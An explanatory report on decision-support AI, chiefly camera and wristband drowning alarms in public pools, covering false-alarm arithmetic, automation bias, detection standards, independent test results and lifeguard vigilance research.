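# Decision-support AI in high-stakes settings: drowning alarms, route advice and other systems that advise people

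## What decision-support AI is and how its advice is judged

A decision-support system is software that gives a person an alert, a score, a forecast or a recommendation and leaves the action to that person. Hospital staff, pilots, weather forecasters and lifeguards use such systems, and so do drivers who get directions from their phones.

On 10 June 2025, a man swimming in the outdoor pool at Inglewood, a suburb of Perth in Western Australia, had a medical episode and slipped below the surface. The lifeguard, Cameron Menzies, did not see him go under. Lynxight, a system of cameras and software that tracks swimmers, then sent an alert to Menzies's smartwatch with the man's exact location and images of him. Menzies entered the water. According to the City of Stirling's *Power of anti-drowning technology on display at Stirling Leisure*, another swimmer in the same lane had already spotted the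 man and pulled him up. Menzies carried him to the end of the pool, and he made a full recovery.

The other example, route advice, is less dramatic and far more common. A driver sets off for a doctor's appointment on a clear road, and the phone suggests a faster route because traffic is likely to jam half an hour ahead. In Waze, Google's navigation app, the driver taps "Rerouting" to take the new route or "No thanks" to stay on the old one, according to Waze's *View alternate routes*.

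In both scenes the software only gives advice. Lifeguards still carry out the rescue when Lynxight raises an alarm, and drivers still steer when Waze suggests a route. Pool operators stress this division of labour. Edwards reported in *Inside the lifesaving AI technology that has already saved two Australians* (August 2026) that about 100 Australian facilities were adopting drowning alerts like Lynxight's. The article quoted an executive of Royal Life Saving Australia, the national water-safety body, who described the alerts as extra support for lifeguards, not a replacement.

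### Four forms of advice

Advice from such systems comes in four main forms:

- An alert interrupts a person with a message that something may need action now, like the one on Menzies's wrist.
- A risk score puts a number or a grade on how likely an event is, such as a hospital patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It can sit on a screen until someone looks at it.
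- A recommendation names an action: take the next exit, climb, order this test.
- A forecast describes a later state of the world, such as a storm's position in three days, and leaves it to the reader to work out what to do.

These forms of advice overlap. Many alerts are based on risk scores. The software continuously scores every patient or swimmer and alerts someone only when a score passes a threshold that a designer or manager has set. Route advice starts as a forecast, though the driver sees only the chosen route. Google says its Maps app combines past speeds on each road with live location data from phones, predicts the traffic further along the trip, and uses that prediction to pick a route.

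Many decision-support systems now use machine learning, in which software extracts its rules from data. Google's traffic predictions, for example, use a graph neural network, a type of model suited to networks such as roads. Other systems are older and simpler. The collision-avoidance equipment in airliners follows rules written by engineers. It calculates how soon two aircraft will be at their closest and issues a warning when that time gets too short. Some sepsis alarms amount to a checklist of temperature, pulse and breathing rate. The old and new systems belong together because the person who gets the advice is in much the same position with either, with little time to act on a message and most of the reasoning behind it out of sight. The older systems also have a record of decades of use, including accidents, which the newer ones lack.

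### Where advice ends and action begins

"Advice" and "action" are less precise terms than they seem, and a model from research on automation helps to define them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions a machine can take over from a person into four classes, which follow the order in which people handle information.

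The first stage is information acquisition, which means sensing the world and filtering the input, as pool cameras do when they pick out swimmers from glare and splashing. The second, information analysis, combines those signals into an assessment, for instance that one swimmer has stopped moving. The third, decision and action selection, is choosing what to do about it, and the fourth, action implementation, is doing it. Alerts, scores and forecasts stop at analysis. A recommendation extends to action selection but leaves implementation to the person. An autopilot that flies the climb by itself also performs the implementation stage, so it is no longer decision support.

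The machine can have more or less control at each stage. At the stage of choosing, software might list several options, recommend one, or go ahead with its choice unless someone objects in time. In route apps, the difference between these can be small. Waze gives the driver two buttons, while Google Maps sometimes switches to the "faster" road unless the driver cancels quickly enough. Android Central's *Is anyone else sick of this unreliable Google Maps tool?* criticised this, and one motorcyclist complained in the comments that a rider with both hands on the handlebar and the phone in a pocket cannot cancel. The driver or rider still steers, so the four-stage model still counts this as advice, even though doing nothing now means accepting it.

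The model describes systems well but is much less reliable for predicting how people will perform with them. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined 18 experiments that other researchers had pooled to test such predictions, and noted that only four had used anyone other than students. In those four, and in their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators, they found little sign of the predicted effects on performance or workload. They also cite airlines that began with a strict hierarchy of automation levels and abandoned it because pilots switch parts of an autopilot on and off in combinations that don't fit any hierarchy.

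### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

Sellers of alarms like to quote a single accuracy figure. Judging an alarm takes at least three.

Sensitivity is the share of real events that a system detects. Specificity is the share of non-events for which it correctly stays silent. Any alert that comes when no real event is under way is a false alarm. A lifeguard whose watch has just buzzed wants to know something else, though, namely how likely it is that this alert is real. That is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be real events, and it depends heavily on the base rate: how often the event occurs among all the cases the system watches. The formula is

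positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The term before the plus sign counts the true alerts and the term after it counts the false ones.

Take an event that happens in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and a system with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Both figures sound good. Over 100,000 cases they produce this:

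| | Real event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No alert | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of 5,085 alerts, 90 are real, or about 1.8%. A person who responds to every alert will respond to roughly 55 false alarms for each real event. This happens without any malfunction, because non-events outnumber events by 999 to 1, so even a 5% error rate among them produces far more false alerts than real ones.

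Perfect sensitivity, which means catching all 100 events, would raise the share of real alerts only to about 2%. Increasing the specificity to 99.9% instead would raise it to 47%. If the event were common, say 1 case in 10, about two in three of the original system's alerts would be real. Test results from a ward full of very sick patients, or from a pool where actors pretend to drown every few minutes, are therefore a poor guide to the share of alerts that will be real on an ordinary day.

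An alert that is right 1.8% of the time can still be worth having, because it identifies cases with about 18 times the usual risk. Fifty-five false alarms are acceptable for saving one life if each takes only a glance to check, but they may not be if each one sends an emergency team running down a corridor.

In real settings, the base rate depends on what people choose to count as an event. Royal Life Saving Australia's *Training in Drowning Detection Systems (DDS)* reports five or six deaths, an estimated 25 non-fatal drownings and about 7,800 rescues a year in the country's public pools. Counting only deaths makes the event more than a thousand times rarer than counting every rescue. The number of cases matters just as much. Aquamotion, a centre near Perth with four pools and smartwatch alerts, had 421,986 visitors in 2025, according to the City of Wanneroo's *Aquamotion lifeguards keep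 watch on swimmers*. Even one false alarm per thousand visitors would come to more than 400 a year there.

These measures suit alerts, and scores once someone has set a threshold. A forecast of a quantity needs a different measure, such as the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions. Recommendations are the hardest to judge because there is no record of what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. An Android Central writer followed a detour that turned a drive of little more than an hour into one of two and a half hours, and estimated that staying on the original route would have saved an hour. That estimate is probably right, but it can't be confirmed.

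### What people do with advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume all is well when it gives no warning, without enough checking. In the classic experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the researchers scripted the aid's prompts and used no AI.

Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge going into the red. Half had a computer aid that prompted them. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right but the aid was not. The aid gave no prompt on six events and a wrong prompt on six others. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the experiment, states that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the gauges. Students with the aid also followed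 an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, even though the gauges showed the correct reading. Skitka calls missing an unprompted event an omission error and following a wrong prompt a commission error.

Professionals act on false computer warnings too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulator trials in which nearly every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire message. Afterwards, the same pilots said such a message alone was not enough to act on.

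Newer work sometimes defines automation bias more narrowly. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians worked with large language models (the technology behind chatbots), defines it as uncritical acceptance of automated output. This definition fits commission errors better than omission errors, where there is no output to accept. Alberdi et al. (2009) object that words like "over-reliance" suggest a lazy or credulous user, when several mechanisms can lead people to miss what an alerting system misses. Managers who blame the user turn to training, which addresses only some of the causes.

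Alarm fatigue is the opposite problem, in which people respond more slowly or weakly to alerts after many false ones. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used the broader term "disuse" for neglecting automation, and named false alarms as a common cause. They traced many of those false alarms to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and missed events without considering the base rate. The table above shows how one system can cause both problems. People learn to ignore its alerts because 98% of them are false, and they also stop looking for events themselves because the system is wrong in only about one in 9,500 cases when it gives no alert.

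An override is a person's decision to act against the system's advice, such as tapping "No thanks" in Waze. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes clinicians turning from decision-makers into reviewers who accept, reject or revise what an AI produces, often with little insight into how the AI produced it. A high override rate may mean that the advice is poor or that the staff are stubborn, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

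Deskilling is the loss of a person's unaided ability through regular use of a system. It is easy to confuse with automation bias but requires different evidence. Skitka's students were inattentive while the aid was running, which does not show that they had forgotten how to read a gauge. To find deskilling, researchers have to take the system away from long-term users and test how well they do the task without it.

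### Accurate, heeded, useful

It helps to judge a decision-support system separately on whether its advice is accurate, whether the advice changes what people do, and whether the outcome improves, because a system can pass one of these tests and fail the next.

Developers mostly evaluate accuracy, which they can measure from recorded data without involving users. Campagner et al. (2026) argue that accuracy and efficiency dominate the design of AI systems, while few evaluations fully examine how the systems influence users' decisions. Their analysis of four medical studies, with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions, found agreement between clinicians and AI as high as 81%, but the influence of the advice varied from study to study. A doctor who would have made the same diagnosis anyway agrees with the AI but gains nothing from its advice, so agreement alone does not measure influence.

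Advice can change what people do without improving the result. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed research with a focus on healthcare and concluded that decision support mostly improves performance but also introduces new errors that often go unrecognised. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, examined 45 studies and found that AI tools sometimes improve clinicians' decisions and sometimes do not, for reasons that are not always clear.

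Skitka's results show how much the assessment of an aid can depend on the outcome chosen. According to the summary of the 1999 paper, students without the aid outperformed those with it, but this was true only on the events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave more correct responses, 88.67 against 83.68. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it did not. If all mistakes are equally serious, the students were better off with the aid. If a mistake on one of those 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary one, they were better off with the gauges alone.

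Two of the three questions have clear answers for the Inglewood rescue. The alert was accurate, and it sent a lifeguard who had seen nothing into the water. The city says the alert also improved his response time but gives no timings, and the swimmer in the same lane had also reached the man. Only a comparison of many incidents, some with the alarm and some without, would show what the alert added to the outcome.

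## How pools detect drowning swimmers, and how well

Drowning people seldom wave or shout. Carballo-Fazanes and Bierens (2020), in *The Visible Behaviour of Drowning Persons*, asked water-safety experts to study public videos of real incidents, most of them in swimming pools. Among 52 people in difficulty, the experts saw nobody wave or appear to call for help. Five people went under straight away with no visible struggle. Another five struggled until they lost consciousness, for 92 seconds on average, and came back to the surface 13 times. Other people were in and around the water in each of those five videos, but nobody recognised what was happening.

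Lifeguard manuals have long relied on a description by Frank Pia, a lifeguard who observed 13 drownings at a New York beach. In what Pia called the instinctive drowning response, a drowning person cannot call out or wave, and presses down on the water with arms out to the sides. The response lasts 20 to 60 seconds. *The experience of drowning* gives the same range for people who cannot swim.

Drowning is quiet, and a lifeguard has a minute or two at most to notice it, often while glare hides what is below the surface or a crowd blocks the view. Harmless behaviour can also look like drowning. Officials quoted in *康文署擬推AI防遇溺系統* (Hong Kong Information Services Department, 2026) mention older people who exercise with their feet hooked on the pool edge and their heads slipping back, and children who hold their breath underwater. Software that watches a pool has to distinguish these people from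 swimmers in trouble.

### Underwater cameras, overhead cameras and wristbands

The older camera method uses underwater cameras in or on the pool walls, with software that searches their pictures for a body that has stopped moving on the bottom. The international standard for such systems, ISO's *Public swimming pools* (2017), describes the target as "a solid mass, without trajectory, lying at the pool basin bottom". This target is fairly well defined, and the view from below avoids surface glare. But the system can only detect people after they sink. Prakash (2018), in *Near-drowning Early Prediction Technique Using Novel Equations (NEPTUNE) for Swimming Pools*, adds that underwater cameras may miss the struggle at the surface.

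Overhead cameras can in principle give an earlier alert, because they cover the surface, where the struggle happens. The software tracks each swimmer from frame to frame and assesses their path and movement. Newer systems do this with deep learning, a form of machine learning in which a many-layered network learns from examples which visual patterns matter. The system planned for Hong Kong's public pools will combine a swimmer's path, position and continued movement, and will treat someone who swims lower and lower as suspicious. Lynxight, the system in the Inglewood rescue, also uses overhead cameras. It needs only one or two, which can be the pool's existing security cameras, according to *Machine vision and analytics suite boosts safety standards and prevents drowning*, a page on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

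Wearable detectors don't use cameras. They usually raise the alarm when the wearer stays below a certain depth for too long, and some also react to an unusual rate of descent, according to *Wearable Pulse Oximeter for Swimming Pool Safety*. *Drowning Detection Systems*, a study by ukactive, a British association for gyms and leisure centres, describes several. The Swedish SenTAG wristband measures pressure and time, and signals a receiver in the pool wall, which alerts the lifeguard. A Swiss wristband, BlueFox, releases a balloon that floats up, flashes and sounds a 100-decibel alarm. Glare, murky water and crowds do not affect these devices, so they also work in lakes. But they protect swimmers only while they are wearing them.

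Some products combine methods. Poseidon, a French system, used paired infrared and ordinary cameras above the water where the pool was up to 2.5 metres deep, and underwater cameras where it was deeper.

### From video frame to alert

The software must first find the swimmers in each video frame. The traditional method is background subtraction, in which the software compares each new frame with a reference image of the pool and treats the differences as possible swimmers. *Deep Learning and 5G and Beyond for Child Drowning Prevention* notes that disturbances at the water's surface can easily be mistaken for objects. *Next-Generation swimming pool drowning prevention strategy integrating AI and IoT technologies* describes one remedy, which is to store a mix of usual values for each pixel and update it continuously, so that water that often flickers no longer stands out. Deep-learning detectors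 can skip the subtraction because they learn from labelled pictures to locate swimmers directly.

The software then links these detections from frame to frame to form a track for every swimmer. It can use this track to calculate how far the person has moved, how erratic their speed is and how their posture changes. It can also estimate whether the person is above or below the surface. *Guidance* (2022), from the Water Incident Research Hub (WIRH), explains that colour helps with this estimate because a sinking swimmer's skin typically looks more saturated.

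A rule then turns these measurements into an alarm. An underwater system may raise the alarm when a body-sized mass has stayed still on the bottom for 10 seconds. An overhead system may combine several measures and raise the alarm when the result passes a threshold. Waiting longer reduces false alarms, since healthy swimmers also pause underwater, but it delays the response to a real drowning. A drowning person may also keep moving. Carballo-Fazanes and Bierens describe an adult whose weak movements continued underwater for almost four minutes, and WIRH warns that gasping or muscle spasms after a cardiac arrest can delay an alarm.

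Finally, the system alerts the lifeguard. At a pool in Wiesbaden, Germany, the lifeguard's smartwatch shows three pictures and a red dot at the swimmer's position, according to The Star's *Robots to the rescue* (2023). At first, roll turns at the end of a lane set off several false alarms. After each alarm, a staff member tells the system whether it was right, and this feedback is used to train it further.

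### From poolside screens to smartwatches

The camera and pressure methods both date from the 1990s. In a talk on the history of these systems, Eisele (2018) said that the first patents appeared in 1999, several years after the inventors applied for them. The early camera patents covered underwater systems that found people after they had sunk.

The systems often sent alerts to a fixed place. ukactive describes Poseidon as having a screen next to the lifeguard's chair, with an audible alarm and a visual one that everyone at the pool can see. Other makers sent alerts to a device the lifeguard carried or wore. SwimEye, from Norway, used a portable radio, and the Italian company AngelEye was offering smartwatches by 2019.

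Machine learning was slower to arrive. WIRH's *Guidance* (2022) lists 18 products in its index of retailers and mentions a machine-learning component for only two, Lynxight and Poseidon. One obstacle was the lack of footage. Prakash noted in 2018 that earlier overhead methods had relied on simulated scenes, and built a detection method from video of a single real drowning, in which a five-year-old struggled for 40 seconds. The paper reports no false positives, but Prakash tested the rules on the same video used to develop them, so the result is little evidence of how well they would work in other pools.

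Overhead systems have since spread widely. Lynxight's own count, in *SwimEye or CCTV-based AI* (2026), is more than 1,000 pools in 16 countries. OECD's *AI System Supports Lifeguards in German Swimming Pools to Prevent Drowning* (2026) reports that several pools in the German state of Hesse use more than 20 cameras and smartwatch alerts. It found no reports of a real emergency there as of June. The price for the Wiesbaden pool was about US$32,000 to US$42,000 a year in 2023.

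### What the standards require

The main standard, ISO 20380, dates from November 2017, and ISO confirmed it after a review in 2023. It covers camera systems in public pools and sets these minimum requirements:

- The alarm must come within 15 seconds of the moment a body lies still on the bottom. The maker fixes the exact time, and pool staff cannot change it.
- The system must detect a test dummy in at least 80% of trials.
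- False alarms must average no more than five a day in each pool over 30 days of normal use. Aqua-aerobics and similar sessions do not count.

For the detection test, staff put a dummy 65 to 100 centimetres long, dressed in a dark one-piece swimsuit, on the bottom of an empty pool at dozens of positions in turn. An alarm counts as a detection only if it comes within two seconds of the system's set time, so between 13 and 17 seconds if the set time is 15. Pools are supposed to repeat the full test every six months and to try one random position every day before opening. ukactive found that staff at some pools could not recall ever doing the full test.

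ISO 20380 defines detection as recognising a stationary mass at the bottom, and ISO warns that systems meeting this standard can still miss people floating on or just below the surface. The definition also reduces the number of alarms that count as false. An alarm for a child lying on the bottom holding her breath counts as a correct detection, even though nobody needs rescuing. Even five false alarms a day adds up to about 1,800 a year from one pool.

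The German guideline DGfdB R 94.15, from June 2019, supplements the ISO standard with tests among swimmers. According to ukactive's comparison of the two, the German test should match real crowding and light as closely as possible, though it sets no minimum number of swimmers. The pass mark is 90%, compared with 80% in the ISO standard. Testers can use an adult or a dummy with movable limbs, in a swimsuit that contrasts as little as possible with the pool. A separate test for false alarms involves five to eight people, and a single alarm means failure. In the ISO version, one swimmer stands still in five places, and two alarms are allowed.

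The German guideline is more lenient in one respect, because it allows the system more time. It argues that software needs longer to analyse a busy pool, that very short times cause more false alarms, and that the extra wait does not worsen a victim's prognosis.

Other products have their own standards. In Germany, DIN's *Druckbasierte Erkennungs- und Alarmierungssysteme für Ertrinkungsunfälle in Schwimmbädern* (2018) covers pressure-based systems. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Computer-vision Drowning Detection Systems for Residential Swimming Pools* (2024) covers home-pool camera systems that signal within 30 seconds.

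### How four systems did in the 2019 tests

In 2019 ukactive tested four systems, each in a different 25-metre pool, with money from Sport England. Two pools had only underwater cameras, one had only overhead cameras, and one had both. The tests were independent in that ukactive ran them, but manufacturers sat on the project's advisory group, and ukactive had agreed not to publish results for individual systems.

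The testers placed a dummy on the bottom, started a stopwatch when it lay still, and gave the system 30 seconds to detect it. They first followed the ISO method in empty pools, then repeated a shorter version with at least ten members of the public swimming. They also ran both tests with a smaller, more lifelike dummy modelled on a child of about eight.

| Test | Positions | Within 2 s of the set time | Within 15 s | Within 30 s |
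|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dummy, empty pool | 192 | 46% | 70% | 84% |
| Standard dummy, swimmers present | 96 | 36% | 41% | 82% |
| Lifelike dummy, empty pool | 192 | 48% | 69% | 85% |
| Lifelike dummy, swimmers present | 96 | 22% | 33% | 66% |

Only the two-second column counts towards the ISO pass mark of 80%. ukactive added the 15-second and 30-second figures for information. In the empty-pool test with the standard dummy, the best of the four pools reached 60% on the two-second measure, so none passed.

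The two-second window penalises early alarms. Two of the four systems were set to 10 seconds, so an alarm after 7 seconds counted as a miss, although lifeguards would prefer the earlier alarm. When ukactive also accepted alarms up to five seconds early, the empty-pool score rose from 46% to 73%. The timing also had some error because a tester had to judge by eye when the dummy had stopped moving.

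Early alarms do not explain the results with swimmers present, where the same allowance raised the score only from 36% to 39%. Accepting alarms up to five seconds early or late raised it to 62%. Most of the alarms outside the window were late, and the systems took more than 15 seconds to find half of the dummies that they found within 30 seconds.

Results also varied widely around the averages. With the standard dummy and swimmers in the water, one pool's system found every dummy within 30 seconds and another's found 46% of them in that time. The pools themselves may explain some of the difference, because they varied in depth, lighting and camera layout.

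Detection was worse in corners and where the dummy lay on a slope. With swimmers present, the systems detected the standard dummy in 9 of 16 corner trials (56%) and the lifelike one in 25 of 64 (39%). ukactive prints 52% for both, which matches neither count, and concludes from the similarity that the type of dummy made no difference in corners. With so few trials the gap could be chance, but the counts don't support that conclusion.

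ukactive used the lifelike dummy to compare skin tones and swimwear as well. It could not find a dark-skinned dummy to buy, so the testers dressed a light one in brown tights and a brown long-sleeved top. In empty pools, detection within 30 seconds ranged from 81% to 90% across the four combinations, with no clear pattern. With swimmers present it ranged from 92% for dark skin and dark shorts to 46% for light skin and light shorts.

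ukactive concluded that colour was not a significant factor. The results do give no sign that the systems missed the darker dummy more often. But each combination had only 24 trials with swimmers present, the testers ran the combinations one after another while the crowd around them changed, and all four pools had white floors, against which a dark body stands out. Brown fabric may not look like wet skin to a camera either. The comparison can't rule out a difference between real swimmers.

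The testers checked for false alarms by having a person stand still in shallow water for 40 seconds. This set off no alarms in 15 trials in otherwise empty pools and one in 15 trials with swimmers present. Nobody counted false alarms over weeks of opening hours, so these results can't be used to estimate what share of a system's alerts would be real in daily use.

### What is known about newer systems

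These figures describe systems from 2019. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the newer commercial overhead systems, so buyers have to rely mainly on the makers' claims and their own trials.

Academic research offers little evidence of how well these systems work in real pools. Chepkorir, Orowe and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in Machine Learning Paradigms for Reliable Swimming Pool Drowning Detection*, reviewed 30 studies and found a mean accuracy above 90%. Only one study had validated its system in real operation, and none had tested a system on a second dataset. Fewer than a tenth dealt with problems such as glare, crowding or swimmers blocking the camera's view of one another. The reviewers rated 29 of the 30 at high risk of bias. Accuracy is also a poor measure because drowning is so rare that a system that never raised an alarm would be right almost all the time.

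A standard for earlier detection is on the way. ISO's *Public swimming pools* (2026), the draft of ISO 20288, covers systems that recognise a person in trouble before the body lies still on the bottom. It defines three behaviours to detect:

- Submersion with struggle: the person stays within 2 metres and goes under at least three times in 45 seconds, for at least 20 seconds in total.
- Submersion without struggle: the person stays underwater for 30 seconds and moves less than 4 metres.
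- Inactivity at the surface: the person lies face down without apparent movement for 45 seconds.

Under the draft, a system would have to detect at least 80% of the test cases overall and at least 60% for each behaviour. The draft allows up to 15 false notifications a day in each pool, three times the limit in ISO 20380. Earlier alerts probably lead to more false notifications, because children at play also go under repeatedly. ISO still listed the document as a draft in February 2026, and parts of the test procedure were unfinished.

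### A drowning, second by second

The time an alarm saves depends heavily on how fast the person sinks. WIRH cites a 2013 study by Hunsucker and Davison in which people took 3 to 102 seconds to reach the bottom of a pool 1.6 metres deep. People float longer if they have more body fat or if they start face down with air trapped in their lungs.

When a swimmer slips under without a struggle, a system that detects bodies on the bottom sounds its alarm 15 seconds after the swimmer comes to rest, if it uses the longest delay that ISO 20380 allows. A system that follows the draft ISO 20288 sounds it after the swimmer has been underwater for 30 seconds. British lifeguards then aim to reach the swimmer within 20 seconds under their 10:20 rule, which also gives them 10 seconds to scan an area.

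| | Sinks in 3 s | Sinks in 102 s |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom detection: alarm | 18 s | 117 s |
| Bottom detection: lifeguard arrives | 38 s | 137 s |
| Draft ISO 20288: alarm | 30 s | 30 s |
| Draft ISO 20288: lifeguard arrives | 50 s | 50 s |

When a swimmer sinks very quickly, the older method is 12 seconds faster. The two methods are equally fast when sinking takes 15 seconds. When it takes longer, the newer method is faster, by almost a minute and a half in the slowest case. If the swimmer never sinks, a bottom-detection system may give no alarm. In the videos that Carballo-Fazanes and Bierens studied, one child floated motionless just under the surface for about three minutes before another visitor pulled the child out.

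A swimmer would struggle at the surface before all this, giving an overhead system or a lifeguard the chance to act sooner. In the same videos, lifeguards who made a rescue did so within 30 seconds. The alarm matters most when nobody has noticed the swimmer, and the times in the table assume that it works as specified. In ukactive's tests with swimmers present, many alarms came up to 15 seconds later than specified, and some did not come within the 30 seconds that the testers waited.

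## What drowning alarms change for lifeguards

The potential benefit of a drowning alarm depends on how often lifeguards miss a swimmer in trouble. Researchers have measured this by sinking dummies in working pools without warning the staff, and by testing lifeguards in a laboratory with film or animation of swimmers.

### How well lifeguards detect drowning unaided

In the summer of 2001, testers put a dummy underwater at more than 90 American pools and timed how long the lifeguards took to notice it. Brener and Oostman reported the results in 2002, and Laxton and Crundall summarise them in *The effect of lifeguard experience upon the detection of drowning victims* (2017). In over 500 tests, fewer than one lifeguard in ten saw the dummy within 10 seconds, and 43% saw it within 30 seconds. Those who found it took 1 minute 14 seconds on average. In 14% of the tests, the lifeguard had not seen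 it after three minutes. Poseidon, which sells drowning alarms, commissioned the tests and stood to gain if lifeguards did badly.

Lifeguards did better in later tests. WIRH's *Research Summary* (2023) reports that Hunsucker and Davison analysed 15,737 observations from 2005 to 2010 and found that 78% of lifeguards spotted the dummy within 30 seconds, though more than one in five still took longer. The gap between 43% and 78% is too wide to be chance, and differences in training, pools or test methods could all help explain it.

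Laboratory studies can compare lifeguards with other people watching the same scenes. Laxton and Crundall filmed volunteers in a 25-metre pool and showed 45 clips, each about 30 seconds long, to 30 lifeguards and 30 people with no lifeguarding experience. Each clip showed three, six or nine swimmers. In 15 clips a swimmer struggled, in 15 a swimmer went limp and floated face down, and in 15 nobody drowned. Participants pressed a key when they saw someone who needed help.

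The researchers excluded six clips in which many people had mistaken harmless behaviour, such as one very long underwater stroke, for drowning. In the remaining clips, lifeguards found 94.8% of the drownings and the other participants found 81.6%. Lifeguards were also faster, taking 3.6 seconds compared with 4.5. But even lifeguards gave false alarms on about a fifth of the clips in which nobody drowned, compared with more than a third for the other participants.

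A score of 94.8% probably overstates what lifeguards manage at work. The participants knew they were looking for a drowning, and two-thirds of the clips contained one. People miss far more when the target is rare. Laxton and Crundall cite an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half the trials, but 30% when they appeared in 1% of trials. Film of real swimmers also seems harder than staged film. In a 2021 study that WIRH summarises, Laxton and others used clips from an American wave pool, and lifeguards found 77% of the swimmers in distress, compared with 64% for non-lifeguards.

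Lifeguards also watch for much longer than 30 seconds at a stretch. In *Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour*, Sharpe and Smith (2024) had 108 working lifeguards watch 32 animated bathers for an hour, the longest spell that the Royal Life Saving Society UK recommends. Every five minutes one bather sank over 30 seconds, for a total of 11 drownings. Lifeguards with more than 100 months of experience did best, and their performance did not fall clearly until the seventh drowning, 35 minutes in. Those with between one year and 100 months were already doing worse by the second drowning. Those with a year or less found no drownings from the 30-minute mark onwards.

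A score of zero among 41 novices suggests that the animation was harder than a real pool. Sharpe and Smith also did not record false alarms, so the study can't show whether the experienced lifeguards pressed the clicker more often when nothing was wrong. The decline over the hour is still worrying because many lifeguards are new. In a 2019 British survey by ukactive, 29% had worked as lifeguards for less than a year.

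Alarm designers need to know whether lifeguards fail to look at the right swimmer or look but fail to recognise the danger. Page and colleagues tested 69 lifeguards on an animated beach with 63 swimmers, one of whom vanished within five seconds. According to Laxton and Crundall, only 12 lifeguards looked at the right part of the screen in the last three and a half seconds, and 7 of those 12 noticed. Laxton and others later suggested that lifeguards' advantage comes mainly from recognising a drowning person once they look at one. If so, an alert with a location and a picture suits them well, because it shows them where to look and lets them judge whether the swimmer is in danger.

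### What lifeguards think of the alarms

ukactive's survey went out by email through the Royal Life Saving Society UK, with a prize draw for those who replied. More than 6,000 lifeguards did. Only 540 of them, or 8%, had worked at a pool with a drowning detection system, and 70 of those 540 said that the system had alerted them to a drowning casualty. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement.

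| Statement | All users (540) | Alerted to a casualty (70) | Never alerted to one (470) |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are too many false alarms | 64% | 74% | 62% |
| I would rather work with a system | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| It is easy to respond to its alarms | 54% | 62% | 52% |
| I can respond quicker with it | 40% | 53% | 37% |
| I don't concentrate so hard with it | 17% | 15% | 18% |

Lifeguards can evidently dislike the false alarms and still want the system. Those it had alerted to a casualty complained more about false alarms than the others, but were also more likely to think it made them faster. That group had only 70 people, so these differences are rough estimates.

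The 17% who admitted to concentrating less are probably an underestimate. Few people will admit in a survey that they watch swimmers less closely, and those whose attention drifts may not notice. One lifeguard wrote about not feeling "the need to pay as much attention", and another complained that colleagues became lazy about ordinary lifeguarding. Others described the opposite problem, alarm fatigue. Lifeguards at one pool got frustrated with the system and assumed it was always wrong.

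Lifeguards also commented on what seemed to set the alarms off, listing dark floor tiles, glare, slow swimmers, people standing still and dark skin tones. One said they cancelled an alarm for the black lines on the pool floor, but the system raised it again several times. The complaint about skin tone is hard to assess because ukactive's dummy tests compared how often the systems detected light and dark dummies, but not how often they gave false alarms for light-skinned and dark-skinned swimmers.

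Screens were another difficulty. Many systems in use in 2019 showed underwater pictures on a poolside monitor, and lifeguards had no agreed way to fit checking it into the 10 seconds they had for scanning the water. Some pools allotted five seconds to the water and five to the screen. In ukactive's focus groups, lifeguards said nobody can check eight screens in 10 seconds. A smartwatch alert avoids much of this problem because the lifeguard only has to look at the watch when it buzzes.

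The Royal Life Saving Society UK has developed a method called Natural Scan: 20, in which lifeguards scan their zone continuously and must be able to reach anyone in it within 20 seconds. The research behind it took place at pools without detection technology, according to ukactive's *Guidance for Automated Monitoring and Detection systems* (2025). So it can't show how lifeguards should divide their attention when they also have a screen or a watch.

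### Five false alarms a day

A pool that opens every day could have up to 1,825 false alarms a year under the ISO 20380 limit of five a day. Australian figures indicate roughly how many real events a pool has in a year.

Australia's public pools have about 7,800 rescues, 25 non-fatal drownings and an average of four deaths a year, according to *Lifeguards Save Lives* (Houston, 2025). *State of Aquatic Facility Infrastructure 2025* (Royal Life Saving Australia, 2025) puts the number of aquatic facilities at 2,103. The table divides the events evenly among the facilities and assumes that each has one pool with the full five false alarms a day.

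| Real event | Total in Australia per year | At an average facility | False alarms per real event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 4 | one in about 530 years | about 960,000 |
| Death or non-fatal drowning | 29 | one in about 73 years | about 132,000 |
| Rescue | 7,800 | 3.7 a year | about 490 |

Even if the system detected every swimmer whom lifeguards now rescue, only about 1 alert in 500 would be for one of them. Over a lifeguard's ten years at an average facility, the chance of any drowning there, fatal or non-fatal, would be roughly one in seven, including when the lifeguard was off shift.

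Five false alarms a day is the limit in the standard, not a measured rate, and a good system may produce far fewer. Many pools also close for part of the year. But even at one false alarm every two days, a tenth of the limit, there would be about 49 for each rescue. A centre with several pools could have several times as many.

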